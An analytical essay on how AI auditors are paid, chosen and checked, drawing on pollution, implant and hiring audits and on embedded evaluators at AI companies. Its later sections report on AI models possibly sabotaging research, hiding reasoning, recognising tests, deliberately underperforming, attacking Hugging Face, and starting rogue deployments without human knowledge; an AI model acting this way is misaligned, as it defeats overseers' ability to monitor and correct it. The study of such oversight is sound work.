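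Accurate reports made plants clean up only where the regulator was likely to act on them, so the reductions came from the worst polluters and the share of readings within the limits hardly changed. The regulator threatened to close a plant or cut off its electricity in fewer than 10% of cases where pollution was less than 1.5 times the limit, but in more than 70% of cases where it was over ten times the limit.

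### What carries over to AI

Duflo and colleagues tested the four changes as a package, so the experiment can't show how much each contributed. Reported pollution jumped when the bonus for accuracy began in the second year. This suggests the bonus helped, but the researchers did not randomise its timing.

They also argue that the parts depend on each other. An auditor who gets a higher fee but no backchecks can take the money and still invent the readings. If companies choose their auditors, auditors still benefit from a reputation for leniency, even when a central fund pays them. An AI scheme that copied only the central fund might therefore not produce the same results.

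The conflict of interest surely carries over to AI audits. Duflo and colleagues cite a comparison of two credit rating agencies, one paid by the companies it rated and the other by investors. Their ratings differed more when the agency paid by companies plausibly had more business at stake. The same audit firms changed their behaviour, which is also encouraging for AI because it suggests that a regulator can get better reports from existing auditors by changing how they work.

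Backchecks are harder to transfer to AI audits. A second team can measure the same chimney ten days later by the same method, and a second auditor can recalculate a hiring model's selection-rate ratio if the developer keeps the old version. But in adversarial testing, a second team that finds a new way around a chatbot's safeguards may have been luckier or had a better idea, so its finding doesn't show that the first team lied. A bonus for agreeing with the second team could even discourage auditors from reporting unusual faults that another team is unlikely to find. A fairer backcheck would rerun the attacks in the auditor's log and confirm that the auditor tried everything it claimed.

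Random assignment also needs enough interchangeable auditors. Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the experiment's first year, and they all did the same standard job. Brundage and colleagues estimate that only a few hundred people work full-time on external safety testing of the most capable AI, and many specialise. A lottery could send experts on deceptive behaviour to test a model on biological weapons, so a regulator would have to draw only from auditors with the right skills.

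An AI auditor needs time to learn a system. For complicated audits, Duflo and colleagues suggest assignments of more than a year. A fixed term of perhaps three years, which neither side could extend or cut short, would give the auditor that time and remove the incentive to go easy on the company to win a renewal.

The last difference is that Gujarat had the legal power to close a plant that submitted no audit, while most AI developers can decline to be audited. Even with that power, about 30% of the plants submitted no audit in a given year.

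### Breast implants and announced visits

A certifier can miss a fraud without falsifying anything. The German company TÜV Rheinland certified breast implants made by the French manufacturer Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), which chose and paid its certifier, as EU law allowed. Between 2002 and 2010, PIP filled implants with a cheap gel that it was not authorised to use.

TÜV inspected PIP every year, and PIP hid the gel during these visits, according to *Confirmation des jugements du tribunal de commerce de Toulon* (2021), a statement from a French appeal court, the Cour d'appel d'Aix-en-Provence. The court said that TÜV should have compared PIP's purchases from its only authorised gel supplier with the number of implants PIP made. The two figures obviously disagreed for several years, which would have called for further investigation, including unannounced visits. The court was sure this would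 have exposed the fraud.

TÜV maintained that its job was to inspect the manufacturing process, not the implants themselves (Medical Xpress, *Court clears German safety body in breast implant scare*, 2015). French courts disagreed about this. A lower court held TÜV liable in 2013, the Aix appeal court cleared it in 2015, and France's highest civil court overturned that decision in 2018. The highest court called vigilance an obligation and said that a certifier with evidence of a problem must take all necessary measures, including surprise visits (Medical Xpress, 2018).

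In February 2021, the Aix court held TÜV liable. It accepted claims from 13,456 women and upheld provisional payments of €3,000 each, but rejected another 6,205 claims because the women's documents didn't prove they had the certified model. That May, another appeal court found TÜV negligent and said that about 2,700 women were due compensation, according to DW's *TÜV guilty of 'negligence' over breast implants* (2021).

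The litigation continued into 2023. Reuters' *Court orders Germany's TUV to pay compensation to faulty breast implant victims* (2023) reports awards to 13 women of between €7,000 and more than €37,000 each. TÜV Rheinland's *Decisions of the French Supreme Court in the PIP breast implant case* (2023) describes further appeals that year, after appeal courts had reached very different conclusions. Citeline's *French Supreme Court Finalizes PIP Fraud Rulings And Executive Sentencings* reports that the highest court recognised TÜV as a victim of the fraud in the separate criminal case against PIP's executives. Because a certifier can be both deceived and careless, that finding is compatible with the compensation awards.

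The rulings against TÜV concerned negligence and don't show that it passed PIP to keep its fees. The case is better evidence against announced visits and narrow inspections than against payment by the company being inspected. But these problems may be connected, since surprise visits cost money and irritate clients, and a certifier competing for business has a reason to do no more than the rules require.

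The provisional payments of €3,000 to each of 13,456 women total about €40 million, far more than a typical certification fee. But the court upheld them 11 years after the fraud ended, by which time the managers who planned the inspections may well have moved on. A penalty that comes so late probably has little influence on how managers plan their next inspection.

The EU's 2017 regulation on medical devices requires certifiers to make an unannounced visit at least once every five years. An AI auditor could similarly test the public product through an ordinary customer account, without telling the developer when. It could also compare two sets of company records, as in the comparison of gel purchases with implants. If a company claims that a safety filter checks every request to its chatbot, the number of requests in its billing records should match the number in the filter's logs.

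### New York's hiring audits

New York City's Local Law 144 leaves the audited employer in control of most of an AI audit. Since July 2023, employers in the city that use certain automated hiring tools have had to commission a bias audit every year and post a summary online. The auditor must have no financial stake in the employer or the result, but the employer chooses and pays the auditor.

The law has no pass mark. The auditor calculates selection-rate ratios for sex, race and ethnicity. Under this law, an employer can keep using a tool that scores 0.5 as long as the employer publishes the figure. Publicity was meant to push employers towards fairer tools.

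Few employers published audit reports or the notices they must give applicants. For *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 students looked for audits from 391 employers in late 2023, spending up to half an hour on each employer. Their search and a follow-up survey found 18 audit reports and 13 notices.

The other 373 employers did not necessarily break the law. The law covers a tool only if it replaces human judgement or substantially assists it, for example because its score counts for more than any other criterion. Employers decide for themselves whether this applies, so one may owe an audit for a tool that another can use without one. Of the 26 that answered the survey, 23 said the law did not apply to them. *Null Compliance* takes its title from this situation, in which outsiders can't tell an exempt employer from one that is breaking the law.

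Of 386 published selection-rate ratios, only nine were below 0.8, the threshold in the four-fifths rule. Groves, Metcalf and colleagues (2024), in *Auditing Work*, interviewed 17 experts and practitioners who worked with the law. But according to *Null Compliance*, a companion study, interviewees said many hiring tools, perhaps most, fall below 0.8. Several auditors said clients had paid for an audit and then not posted it.

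One employer took its report down before the students began their search, and an archived copy shows ratios below 0.8 for two groups. The employer may have stopped using the tool, in which case it had no duty to publish. But employers have a motive to hide bad results. The fine for not publishing is at most $1,500 a day, or $547,500 a year, while a published ratio below 0.8 could help applicants win a lawsuit that costs the employer much more. So the public may see mostly good results even if every auditor is honest.

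Groves and colleagues also found that employers and the vendors of hiring tools were reluctant to share data with auditors, and that people in the field disagreed about who counted as a legitimate auditor. They found that industry lobbying had narrowed the definition of a covered tool until most companies considered themselves exempt. Auditors would earn more under a stricter law, so they have an interest in calling the current one weak. But the auditors' account of unpublished audits is more credible because it embarrasses their own clients.

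For *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) collected every audit they could find up to November 2024, a total of 116 audits in 44 reports. They found audits for only about 2% of the 500 largest US companies. They also showed that many tools could be violating the four-fifths rule after accounting for missing data.

An invented example shows how missing data can hide a disparity. Suppose that a tool selects 200 of 400 men and 180 of 400 women, a ratio of 0.90. It also selects 200 of another 400 applicants who didn't state their sex. If half of these applicants were women, and the tool selected 60 women and 140 men from the group, the ratio for all applicants would be 0.71. The auditor could follow the city's rules exactly and still publish 0.90.

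In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, called New York City's enforcement of its AI hiring law "ineffective". DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) summarises the findings. The responsible city agency reviewed 32 published audits and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff reviewed the same audits and found at least 17 potential problems. The agency relied on complaints to find violations, but 75% of the staff's test calls to the city's hotline about hiring tools never reached it. The agency had not used its own enforcement workbook or consulted the city's technology office.

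The agency has agreed to most of the recommendations, including demonstrations of hiring tools where appropriate. Until it carries them out, an auditor or employer who cuts corners is unlikely to be caught.

### Other ways to pay and choose

Brundage and colleagues write that organisations that assess AI now depend on payments from AI companies and on philanthropy. They warn that auditors who compete for contracts from the companies they judge may stop scrutinising them properly, as happened in finance before the 2008 crisis. They list several alternatives but recommend none, because there is too little evidence about which would work. The table compares the main options, including some that a regulator could combine.

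| Arrangement | What it improves | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Companies pay into a common fund | A company can't withhold the fee after a bad report | If companies still choose, auditors still want to please them |
| A regulator assigns the auditor | Companies can't shop for leniency | The regulator must have legal power and match auditors' skills to the job |
| An insurer chooses and pays | The payer loses money if the auditor misses a costly fault | The insurer cares mainly about losses it covers |
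| Government staff do the tests | The testers have no fee to protect | Slow hiring, and political pressure |
| Philanthropists pay | The auditor needs no money from the company | It still needs the company's permission to test |
| An inspector checks the auditors | A false pass is more likely to come to light | The inspector needs skills that are scarce |

Paying auditors from a common fund and having a regulator assign them work best together, as they did in Gujarat. The fund could cost companies little. Brundage and colleagues think that even a small levy could pay for a large expansion of AI auditing. At 0.1% of revenue, for example, a developer with $10 billion in yearly revenue would contribute $10 million.

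Brundage and colleagues like the idea of involving insurers because insurers lose money when they misjudge a risk. Two of the paper's many contributors work at the AI Underwriting Company, which has a commercial interest in this idea. Insurers have less incentive to judge a risk well when the possible harm is much larger than the policy limit. If an insurer covers a developer for up to $50 million and a failure does $5 billion of damage, the insurer bears 1% of the loss. It has good reason to pay for tests of common, moderately expensive failures, but much less reason to look for a rare catastrophe. It may also prefer to raise the premium or exclude AI from the policy instead of asking for fixes.

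Business customers could also pay, especially in regulated sectors such as health care. They want accurate results because they bear some of the harm when a system fails. But each would rather have others pay for an audit that everyone can read, so a levy on all of them would probably work better than voluntary contributions.

Auditors funded by philanthropy don't have to depend on fees from the companies they audit. METR, for example, declines payment from AI companies for its evaluations. But these auditors may still need early access to the next model. Brundage and colleagues note that AI companies take part voluntarily and largely control the terms, so testers may feel pressure to soften their findings to be invited back. Donors may also have their own interests, such as shares in an AI company or strong opinions about AI risk, so auditors should disclose who funds them.

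### Inspecting the auditors

An inspector of auditors raises the expected penalty for a false pass. Suppose the inspector repeats 20% of audits, chosen at random, and each repeat has a 70% chance of revealing a false pass. A false pass then has at least a 14% chance of being exposed, so a penalty of about $3.2 million is enough to outweigh the $450,000 in future fees. Clients can still choose and pay their auditors, which makes this reform easier to introduce than random assignment.

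Brundage and colleagues propose a nonprofit "auditor of auditors" based on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which the US Congress created in 2002 to oversee the auditors of listed companies. That board decides which firms may audit, investigates them and can fine them. The AI body would write standards for the government to approve and could revoke an auditor's accreditation. They also want standard contracts, so that companies can't choose an auditor for its lenient terms.

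Someone would still have to make sure that the inspector is honest. In Gujarat, the colleges that did the backchecks belonged to a different class of auditor and could never take on the plants in the experiment as audit clients, so they had less reason to be lenient. Duflo and colleagues still warn that inspectors and auditors might start to collude if the system ran for longer than two years. An inspector of AI systems could reduce this risk by rotating its staff and publishing how often its results differ from the auditors'.

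The scarcity of auditors is a bigger obstacle in AI. If only three organisations can test a model for a certain danger, suspending one leaves only two. The inspector may hesitate to do that, and the auditors will know it. Smaller penalties, such as fines or publication of the faulty audit, would be easier to apply.

### Independence against speed and expertise

The main objection to replacing private auditors with public ones is that public auditors may be slower and know less. *Public vs Private Bodies* (Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, 2024) compares auditing in nine industries and describes a trade-off in which public bodies are more independent but often can't hire or change direction quickly. Private auditors adapt faster, but those that depend on clients for repeat business tend to be lenient.

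A private auditor with more expertise can report more faults than an independent public tester, even if it withholds some of what it finds. Suppose the private auditor finds 80% of serious faults and reports 60% of those, while the public tester finds 40% and reports them all. The private auditor then reports 48% of all serious faults, compared with the public tester's 40%. But the private auditor is most likely to hide the faults that would most hurt its client, so the public tester's shorter list could still be more valuable.

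Public bodies don't always do better work, either, even when they don't need the business of the companies they oversee. Gujarat's High Court introduced private audits because people thought the state's own inspections had failed. In New York, the public agency overlooked most of the potential problems that the Comptroller's staff found in the same documents.

A government can pay for expertise if it considers the risk serious enough. Brundage and colleagues report that the UK AI Security Institute has more than 100 technical staff and a budget of £66 million a year, while METR has roughly 21 to 50 employees. The US government's testing centre has much less money than the UK institute. Stein and colleagues estimate that a large jurisdiction such as the US or the EU might need hundreds of public employees to audit advanced AI, as it does for nuclear safety.

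They recommend that public bodies take part directly in the most safety-critical tests, particularly those that need access to a model's internal workings. Private auditors under public oversight would examine governance and security, and run tests that need only ordinary access. This matches the nine industries they studied, where governments were more involved when the risks were severe, the information was sensitive and a few large companies dominated the market. They describe who does the auditing in each industry but don't measure which arrangements work best, so their study is stronger evidence that this division is common than that it works.

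## Evaluators working inside AI companies

In autumn 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to let outside organisations place staff inside the companies. These evaluators can study a model while the company is still training and using it, and can follow up a finding for weeks. This arrangement is better suited to repeated audits than a short test of a finished product is. But the companies admit the evaluators voluntarily, decide what they may see and can remove material from their reports.

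### Why evaluators moved inside

Until recently, outside evaluators often tested only the final version of a model, shortly before its release, which left little time to fix faults. If evaluators have ten days and report a serious fault on the eighth, a developer that needs three weeks to retrain the model has to postpone the launch or release the model without a retest.

Apollo Research, which tests whether AI models covertly work against their developers, argues in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that extra time would not be enough. It points out that companies use new models internally, often long before release, so a model could corrupt its successor's training data before any outsider had tested it.

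Many risks also depend on how the company behaves. An outside evaluator who can only query the model can't learn whether the company monitors all its AI agents or what staff do when an agent acts suspiciously. Apollo's third reason is evaluation awareness. An evaluator who can read records of ordinary internal use can see how the model behaves when it has less reason to think it is being tested.

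Apollo's main example is a 2026 attack by OpenAI's AI agents on Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Apollo says that tests of a final version could not have caught the problem, because it arose much earlier in development. Apollo wants to work as an embedded evaluator, so it stands to benefit from this conclusion, but that doesn't affect whether its point about timing is correct.

METR had already begun to look beyond individual models. It said in a progress report (METR, 2025) that it would periodically assess the risk of losing control of AI at each company as a whole and combine the results into public reports on the industry.

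### METR's review of a risk report

METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) documents a repeated audit from before the embedding agreements. Anthropic had written a report arguing that the risk of sabotage from its models Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 was very low but not negligible. Sabotage here means harmful actions that a model takes on its own and that contribute to a later catastrophe.

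Anthropic's report examined nine routes to harm, such as a model hiding weaknesses in code or undermining safety research. It relied on three general claims about Opus 4:

- It was unreliable at long, complex tasks.
- It could not reliably hide its reasoning during such tasks.
- It was unlikely to have dangerous goals that stayed the same from one conversation to the next.

On 20 August, Anthropic gave a small METR team a draft with its planned redactions marked. Anthropic soon added a draft review by its own internal critics. METR asked for more evidence, Anthropic answered in writing and in calls, and both sides revised their documents several times. METR's published review covers the version it received on 26 October.

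METR classed an issue as minor if it was very unlikely to change the main conclusion. A significant issue cast real doubt on a claim but did not overturn the conclusion, and a critical issue would probably have affected the conclusion. An earlier version of the review listed 17 minor and 6 significant issues, and the published version listed 9 minor and 3 significant ones.

These totals don't show how many issues Anthropic resolved, because some of the issues in the published version were new. If four of the nine minor issues were new, for example, five of the original 17 remained and Anthropic had resolved 12. It also dealt with some points METR had raised in conversation that the earlier count may not include.

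METR agreed that the risk was low but thought Anthropic had been too confident about some of its evidence. In particular, Opus 4 might have learned to recognise tests without mentioning them in its written reasoning. METR considered this less worrying for a model with such limited abilities than it would be for a stronger one.

### The checklist and the interview

METR could not search Anthropic's training records, so it listed the assumptions on which its judgement depended. It asked Anthropic to say whether it could confirm each one and to explain briefly. METR calls this list an assurance checklist. The assumptions included the following:

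- Nobody had trained the model to conceal a dangerous ability.
- The model had no surprising features that METR hadn't heard about.
- Training had not directly penalised the model for writing about deception or other misbehaviour in its reasoning.
- Nobody had seen the model deliberately do badly on a test.

METR published the checklist questions but could not publish the answers. A checklist makes it harder for a company to mislead an evaluator by omission, because the company has to answer direct questions in writing. METR also asked Anthropic to let its employees read the answers, so that anyone who knew an answer was misleading could object.

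The checklist led to METR's most useful follow-up question, which was about how training affects a model's written reasoning. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers search it for signs of bad intentions. If training penalises a model for writing about misbehaviour, the model may stop writing about it and still misbehave, which would make its reasoning weaker evidence of what it will do.

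Anthropic first answered that training had put negligible pressure on the reasoning. When METR asked for details, the company investigated further and found evidence that the pressure may not have been negligible. It revised parts of its report and later described publicly how it had handled such pressure in Opus 4 and two newer models.

An assessor who had stopped at the checklist would have left with a doubtful answer, even if nobody at Anthropic had meant to mislead. The second question exposed the problem, but METR still depended on Anthropic to search its own records and report honestly what it found. METR also said in the review that it couldn't directly verify the company's estimates of how much computing power, adjusted for better methods, went into each model.

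To check the answers another way, METR asked to interview employees who had not seen them. Anthropic invited volunteers through its internal Slack and let METR contact them and other employees privately. METR had managed to interview only one person by the time it published, and noticed no substantial inconsistencies.

One interview is weak evidence. Suppose 20% of the employees who know about a subject would contradict the company's answer. Interviewing a randomly chosen employee who knows about the subject would reveal the contradiction 20% of the time, and interviewing fourteen would reveal it about 96% of the time (1 − 0.8¹⁴). Volunteers aren't a random sample, however, and employees with bad news may be less willing to come forward.

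Anthropic also had a right to review METR's text before publication, under a nondisclosure agreement. Anthropic made no changes, and METR said the process had not altered its conclusions or tone. METR understood that Anthropic would check only for leaks of confidential information, but this understanding was informal. The pymetrics auditors had a written right to the final say, which would protect an auditor better if the company disliked the result.

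### A better argument or a safer model

Anthropic had released both models before METR began its official review, and the revisions changed what the company wrote about them. Correcting the account of training pressure made the report more accurate but did not change how Opus 4 had been trained. The number of significant issues, which fell from six to three, measures only the quality of Anthropic's case, though readers could easily take the drop to mean that the model became safer.

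A better argument can still prevent harm. If a company wrongly believes it can trust a model's written reasoning, it may give the model too much freedom. Correcting that belief gives the company a reason to add other safeguards.

Later models may also have benefited. METR had recommended avoiding unnecessary training pressure on models' reasoning, and it found Anthropic's suggested steps for future models promising. It also recommended keeping better records of incidents, predicting each model's abilities in advance, and trying to filter discussions of scheming out of training data. To find out whether any of this improved a system, an evaluator would have to examine how Anthropic trained its next models.

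In May 2026, METR (2026) published its assessment of part of Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report. Anthropic had argued that there was very little risk of Claude Opus 4.6, or a weaker model, causing a catastrophe by automating research in any field. METR found that the report didn't adequately support this claim.

METR criticized a survey of how Anthropic's staff used the model for its small sample, framing and coarse answer options. It also found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR accepted the company's conclusion because of other evidence that had appeared since the model's release, including METR's own tests. It would probably have rejected the conclusion based on the original report's evidence alone.

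METR could say both that the argument in Anthropic's report failed and that the report's conclusion about the model was probably right. A certifier would have had to decide whether it was certifying the argument or the conclusion. METR also published its original review alongside an updated one that anticipated Anthropic's revisions, and advised readers to use the original, so they could see how weak the evidence had been before Anthropic improved it.

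### A pilot at four companies

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* extended this work to Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their unedited reasoning, and answered questions about how it used and monitored AI. METR wrote a private report for each company, and the companies approved which non-public information METR could disclose. METR then wrote a public report about all four.

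It concluded that AI agents inside the companies could plausibly start small "rogue deployments", in which agents run without human knowledge or permission. It did not think the agents could make such deployments hard to shut down, but it expected doing so to become easier for them within months.

The companies could not veto the public report, which was an improvement on some earlier agreements. But until a company approved the use of its non-public information, it could leave the pilot without the public finding out. If a fifth company had joined and then left after a bad result, readers would have seen the same report on the other four.

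METR also described how its need for good relationships with the companies affected its judgement. It set a relatively high bar for objecting to redactions and avoided inviting comparisons between companies. In some cases it left out an unflattering claim that was neither "solidly defensible" nor particularly relevant. Leaving out a poorly supported claim is often good practice, but METR's account is direct evidence that an evaluator who needs to be invited back may treat a company more gently, even when it takes no money and believes its conclusions are sound.

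### The 2026 agreements

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised "ongoing, employee-like access" for an outside team. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, then made a similar promise, but the two companies' agreements were quite different.

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced METR's access in October. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that Anthropic provides equipment and workspace and can require redactions of certain sensitive findings. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (2026) says Anthropic can't veto publication.

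In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* introduced the four participants in its programme: METR, Apollo Research, the nonprofit research lab Transluce, and Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of models. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives the fullest published terms.

| Term | Anthropic, October 2026 | OpenAI, November 2026 |
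|---|---|---|
| Staff | Six from METR | Six from Apollo, plus teams from the other three; OpenAI must approve Transluce's staff |
| Access | Internal tools and systems, nearly on a par with Anthropic's own risk-assessment team | Selected models, data and records for each assessment; OpenAI decides on requests for more |
| Scope | Assessments of the risks from Anthropic's models | Agreed questions, mainly about models' behaviour and safeguards during training and internal use |
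| Pay | METR accepts none | METR and Transluce accept none; OpenAI covers Transluce's computing costs |
| Redaction and delay | Anthropic can require narrow redactions | OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for a delay |
| Veto | None over METR's reports | Transluce controls its report, but can't publish results on models that OpenAI uses only internally |
| Length | Ongoing | Six weeks for Transluce and four months for Apollo |

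Both arrangements are voluntary. OpenAI can end its programme by not renewing the pilots, although it and Transluce plan to do a more complete assessment in early 2027. METR can stay at Anthropic only as long as the company wants it there.

The ban on publishing results from internal-only models removes part of the reason for working inside OpenAI. Transluce will have access to at least one such model. If it finds a fault that no released model has, it can tell OpenAI but not the public. Its complete findings will go to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, so people above the company's management will see them.

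Transluce calls its access "not comparable" to an employee's. It will publish which access requests OpenAI granted or refused and how the refusals affected its conclusions, so readers will be able to judge how much it missed. It can also take disputes to executives and then to the board committee, though neither right guarantees that it will see what it needs.

Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls the freedom to explain such limits "meta-transparency" and treats it as essential. Apollo will examine whether training encourages models to subvert their developers' controls, whether tests can provoke this, whether it happens during internal use, and whether the models' reasoning would reveal it. Apollo plans two public reports, which will list the questions it couldn't answer.

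*OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Apollo on two further rules. OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential information, but may not ask for a redaction merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish information from conversations with employees unless it can establish that information independently or OpenAI formally confirms it, which Apollo calls attestation.

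Suppose an employee tells Apollo that OpenAI skipped a safety test. If no record of the test exists and OpenAI declines to confirm the employee's account, Apollo can't publish the claim. It can say that OpenAI declined an attestation and explain how this limited its conclusions. Readers would learn that something was missing, but perhaps not how serious it was. The rule does protect OpenAI from rumours and honest mistakes, which are a risk when evaluators rely on casual conversations.

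Evaluators may also find it hard to arrange conversations with employees. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports critics' objection that Apollo must involve OpenAI before discussing anything substantive with employees who are not on an approved list. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, said that only two of the four organisations seemed to be allowed to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal Slack. She argued that employees help evaluators find their blind spots.

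OpenAI told NPR that no standards exist yet for embedded evaluation and that it expects to deepen these relationships. It also said that assessors can ask to speak to more employees. That is better than a fixed list, but an employee who wants to report a problem privately may not want the company to know about the conversation.

Mowshowitz welcomes the choice of evaluators and OpenAI's decision to act voluntarily, but argues that the terms fall short of Altman's promise. He notes that Goodfire's main audience is OpenAI's own researchers, and compares its role to contract work. He also cites a report that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, an offer Goodfire reportedly turned down because it thought it could be more valuable on its own. Goodfire may still help OpenAI repair its models, but an adviser to the developer is in a weaker position to judge the repairs.

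METR's part of the programme is narrower than its role at Anthropic but still in-depth. It will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a kind of training that rewards successful behaviour. METR will set its own priorities within that run and examine versions of the model from different stages of training. A narrow scope is less of a problem if the evaluator can choose what to examine within it.

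### The assessment of Anthropic's research speed

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined whether AI was speeding up Anthropic's AI development. If AI systems do much of the work of building their successors, AI abilities could grow faster than anyone can test them.

Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the work lasted eleven weeks, from 12 August to 29 October, and took the equivalent of about 2.5 full-time staff. The team studied internal data and held about 15 interviews, many more than in the 2025 review. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free access to its models, which METR used mostly to analyse data.

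METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though this result depends on the method used.

| Method | Speed compared with the earlier period |
|---|---|
| METR's overall judgement | About 2 times; 1.3 or 3 would not surprise METR |
| Anthropic's main index of benchmark scores | 1.9 times (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
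| The same index with other choices of analysis | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 times |

METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the current acceleration. Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems or unreleased models. METR's work with interviews and internal records over a few months roughly matches the second of the four assurance levels that Brundage and colleagues proposed.

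Readers can check much less of the work than METR could. Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative for its conclusions about risk, saying it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other developers move faster. METR was free to state its highest-level conclusions, disclose that Anthropic had redacted evidence, and say whether its findings depended on what was removed. It also published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss.

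In 2025, by contrast, METR had called Anthropic's redactions relatively small. It considered how much was redacted, the reasons given, how the company's interests weighed against the public's, and how much the redactions mattered to METR's disagreements with the report. METR asked Anthropic to summarise some redacted information about how the models differed, and Anthropic added some details. Evidence about the speed of research may be harder to summarise because the methods that make research faster are valuable to competitors.

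Redactions can mislead readers even if nobody intends them to. Suppose an evaluator finds five reassuring pieces of evidence in public test scores and five worrying ones in internal records. If the company removes everything non-public, readers see only the reassuring evidence. The evaluator can warn them that its conclusion rests on all ten pieces, but they have to trust its interpretation. METR said that much of the redacted evidence at Anthropic had several plausible interpretations, so other experts might have read it differently.

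AP (2026) left out most of these complications when it reported the main estimate, that Anthropic was developing its systems around twice as quickly as a year earlier. It also called METR an "independent monitoring group". Anyone who relies on that summary needs to know who controlled the published evidence.

### A disagreement over a warning threshold

Anthropic had set itself an early warning threshold for the automation of research. In the public version of its August 2026 Risk Report, it said AI had sped up its research considerably but had not yet doubled the pace.

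*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version was less certain. Anthropic's central estimate was just below two. The company thought this was more likely to be too high than too low, but also considered it plausible that the true factor was above two. METR calculated from figures in the private version that one indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

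METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low. But it thought the company had plausibly crossed its early warning threshold by then.

The company set the threshold, measured itself against it and chose how to describe an uncertain result close to it. A fixed threshold is supposed to leave little room for argument after a test, but no plausible measurement of research speed is precise enough to distinguish 1.97 from 2. A rule written in advance could have avoided the dispute, for instance by counting the threshold as crossed once the company could no longer rule that out with 90% confidence.

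An outsider with only the public report would have seen a company below its threshold, without knowing how close it was. METR's access let it correct that impression without proving that the company had crossed the threshold.

### Secrecy and public evidence

Anthropic says it keeps some information from the public because malicious people could use it or because it is commercially sensitive, such as details of computing power and training. The company therefore wants evaluators to see this information and report reasoned conclusions. It says evaluators need expertise and should not own shares in the company or depend on it financially or operationally.

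Attackers could steal secrets that AI companies share with evaluators. METR (2026) disclosed two security incidents from that year. In March, attackers stole a key that gave access to public models and used up a large amount of credit. In May, attackers probed METR's systems but failed to reach internal data. METR believes the attackers obtained no sensitive information, but it called the incidents near-misses and spent more on security.

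To limit leaks, METR (2026) sorts information into six levels of confidentiality. Only researchers directly involved with an unreleased model know about it, and they refer to it by a code name. These restrictions make it safer for companies to share secrets, but fewer colleagues can challenge the researchers' interpretation.

Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that evaluators should publish as much of their evidence as possible. She helped write METR's report on the Hugging Face attack but is giving her own views here. She thinks it is too early to talk of "verifying" companies' safety claims, because most are too vague to prove or disprove. In her view, evaluators should act more like scientists, forming hypotheses about a risk and looking for many kinds of evidence.

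She describes three benefits of publishing this evidence:

- Companies can learn from each other's safety methods. Legal and social barriers make it hard for competitors to share details privately.
- Scientists outside the companies can join the debate over safety standards. They have less to gain from rapid development than company employees do.
- Experts can judge the evaluators, and companies find it harder to benefit from hiring a lenient one.

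The third benefit is the most relevant to evaluators working inside AI companies. If an evaluator publishes only a verdict, readers have to trust both its competence and its independence, but if it also publishes its data and methods, they mainly have to trust that it isn't lying.

Cotra accepts that evaluators can't publish everything. METR's Hugging Face report explained the methods but left out the code and prompts. The November assessment of Anthropic fell much further short of her standard. Her argument suggests that a second group of experts should see unpublished evidence of this kind under the same confidentiality rules, so that the public doesn't depend on one organisation's judgement. It doesn't settle whether Anthropic should have released the missing evidence, since details that speed up other developers could also increase the risk.

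### METR's independence

Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not, citing METR's ties to the company, its size and its lack of authority. The essay appeared in September, after Amodei proposed embedded evaluators but before Anthropic announced METR's terms.

METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a shared research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges objects that METR would probably have to withdraw because of these ties if it followed the rules for accountants. The ties weaken METR's independence in appearance, and it could reduce the problem by keeping staff with close personal ties to Anthropic away from work on that company.

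METR's financial ties are less clear-cut. It accepts no compensation for its risk assessments, but companies have given it access to their models and free use of them. Gyges argues that the free use is worth millions of dollars. METR also received a $10 million grant through a programme at the research organisation RAND. The essay traces this money to Coefficient Giving, a charitable funder whose main donors have invested in Anthropic. Gyges suspects that Coefficient Giving expected the money to reach METR, but admits to having no proof.

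METR's published work provides some evidence of independent judgement. METR called the support for Anthropic's February conclusion inadequate, contradicted the company's account of its warning threshold and told readers how much evidence the company had removed. But the public sees only the criticism that METR chose to publish, and METR has acknowledged holding back some unflattering claims in the four-company pilot.

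The staffing objection is strong if METR is supposed to oversee all of Anthropic. Gyges puts METR's staff at about 35 and Anthropic's in the thousands. Six people can't watch everything that happens at the company, but they can investigate a few precise questions, as in the November assessment, which used fewer than three full-time staff. A report on those questions shouldn't reassure anyone about the rest of what the company does.

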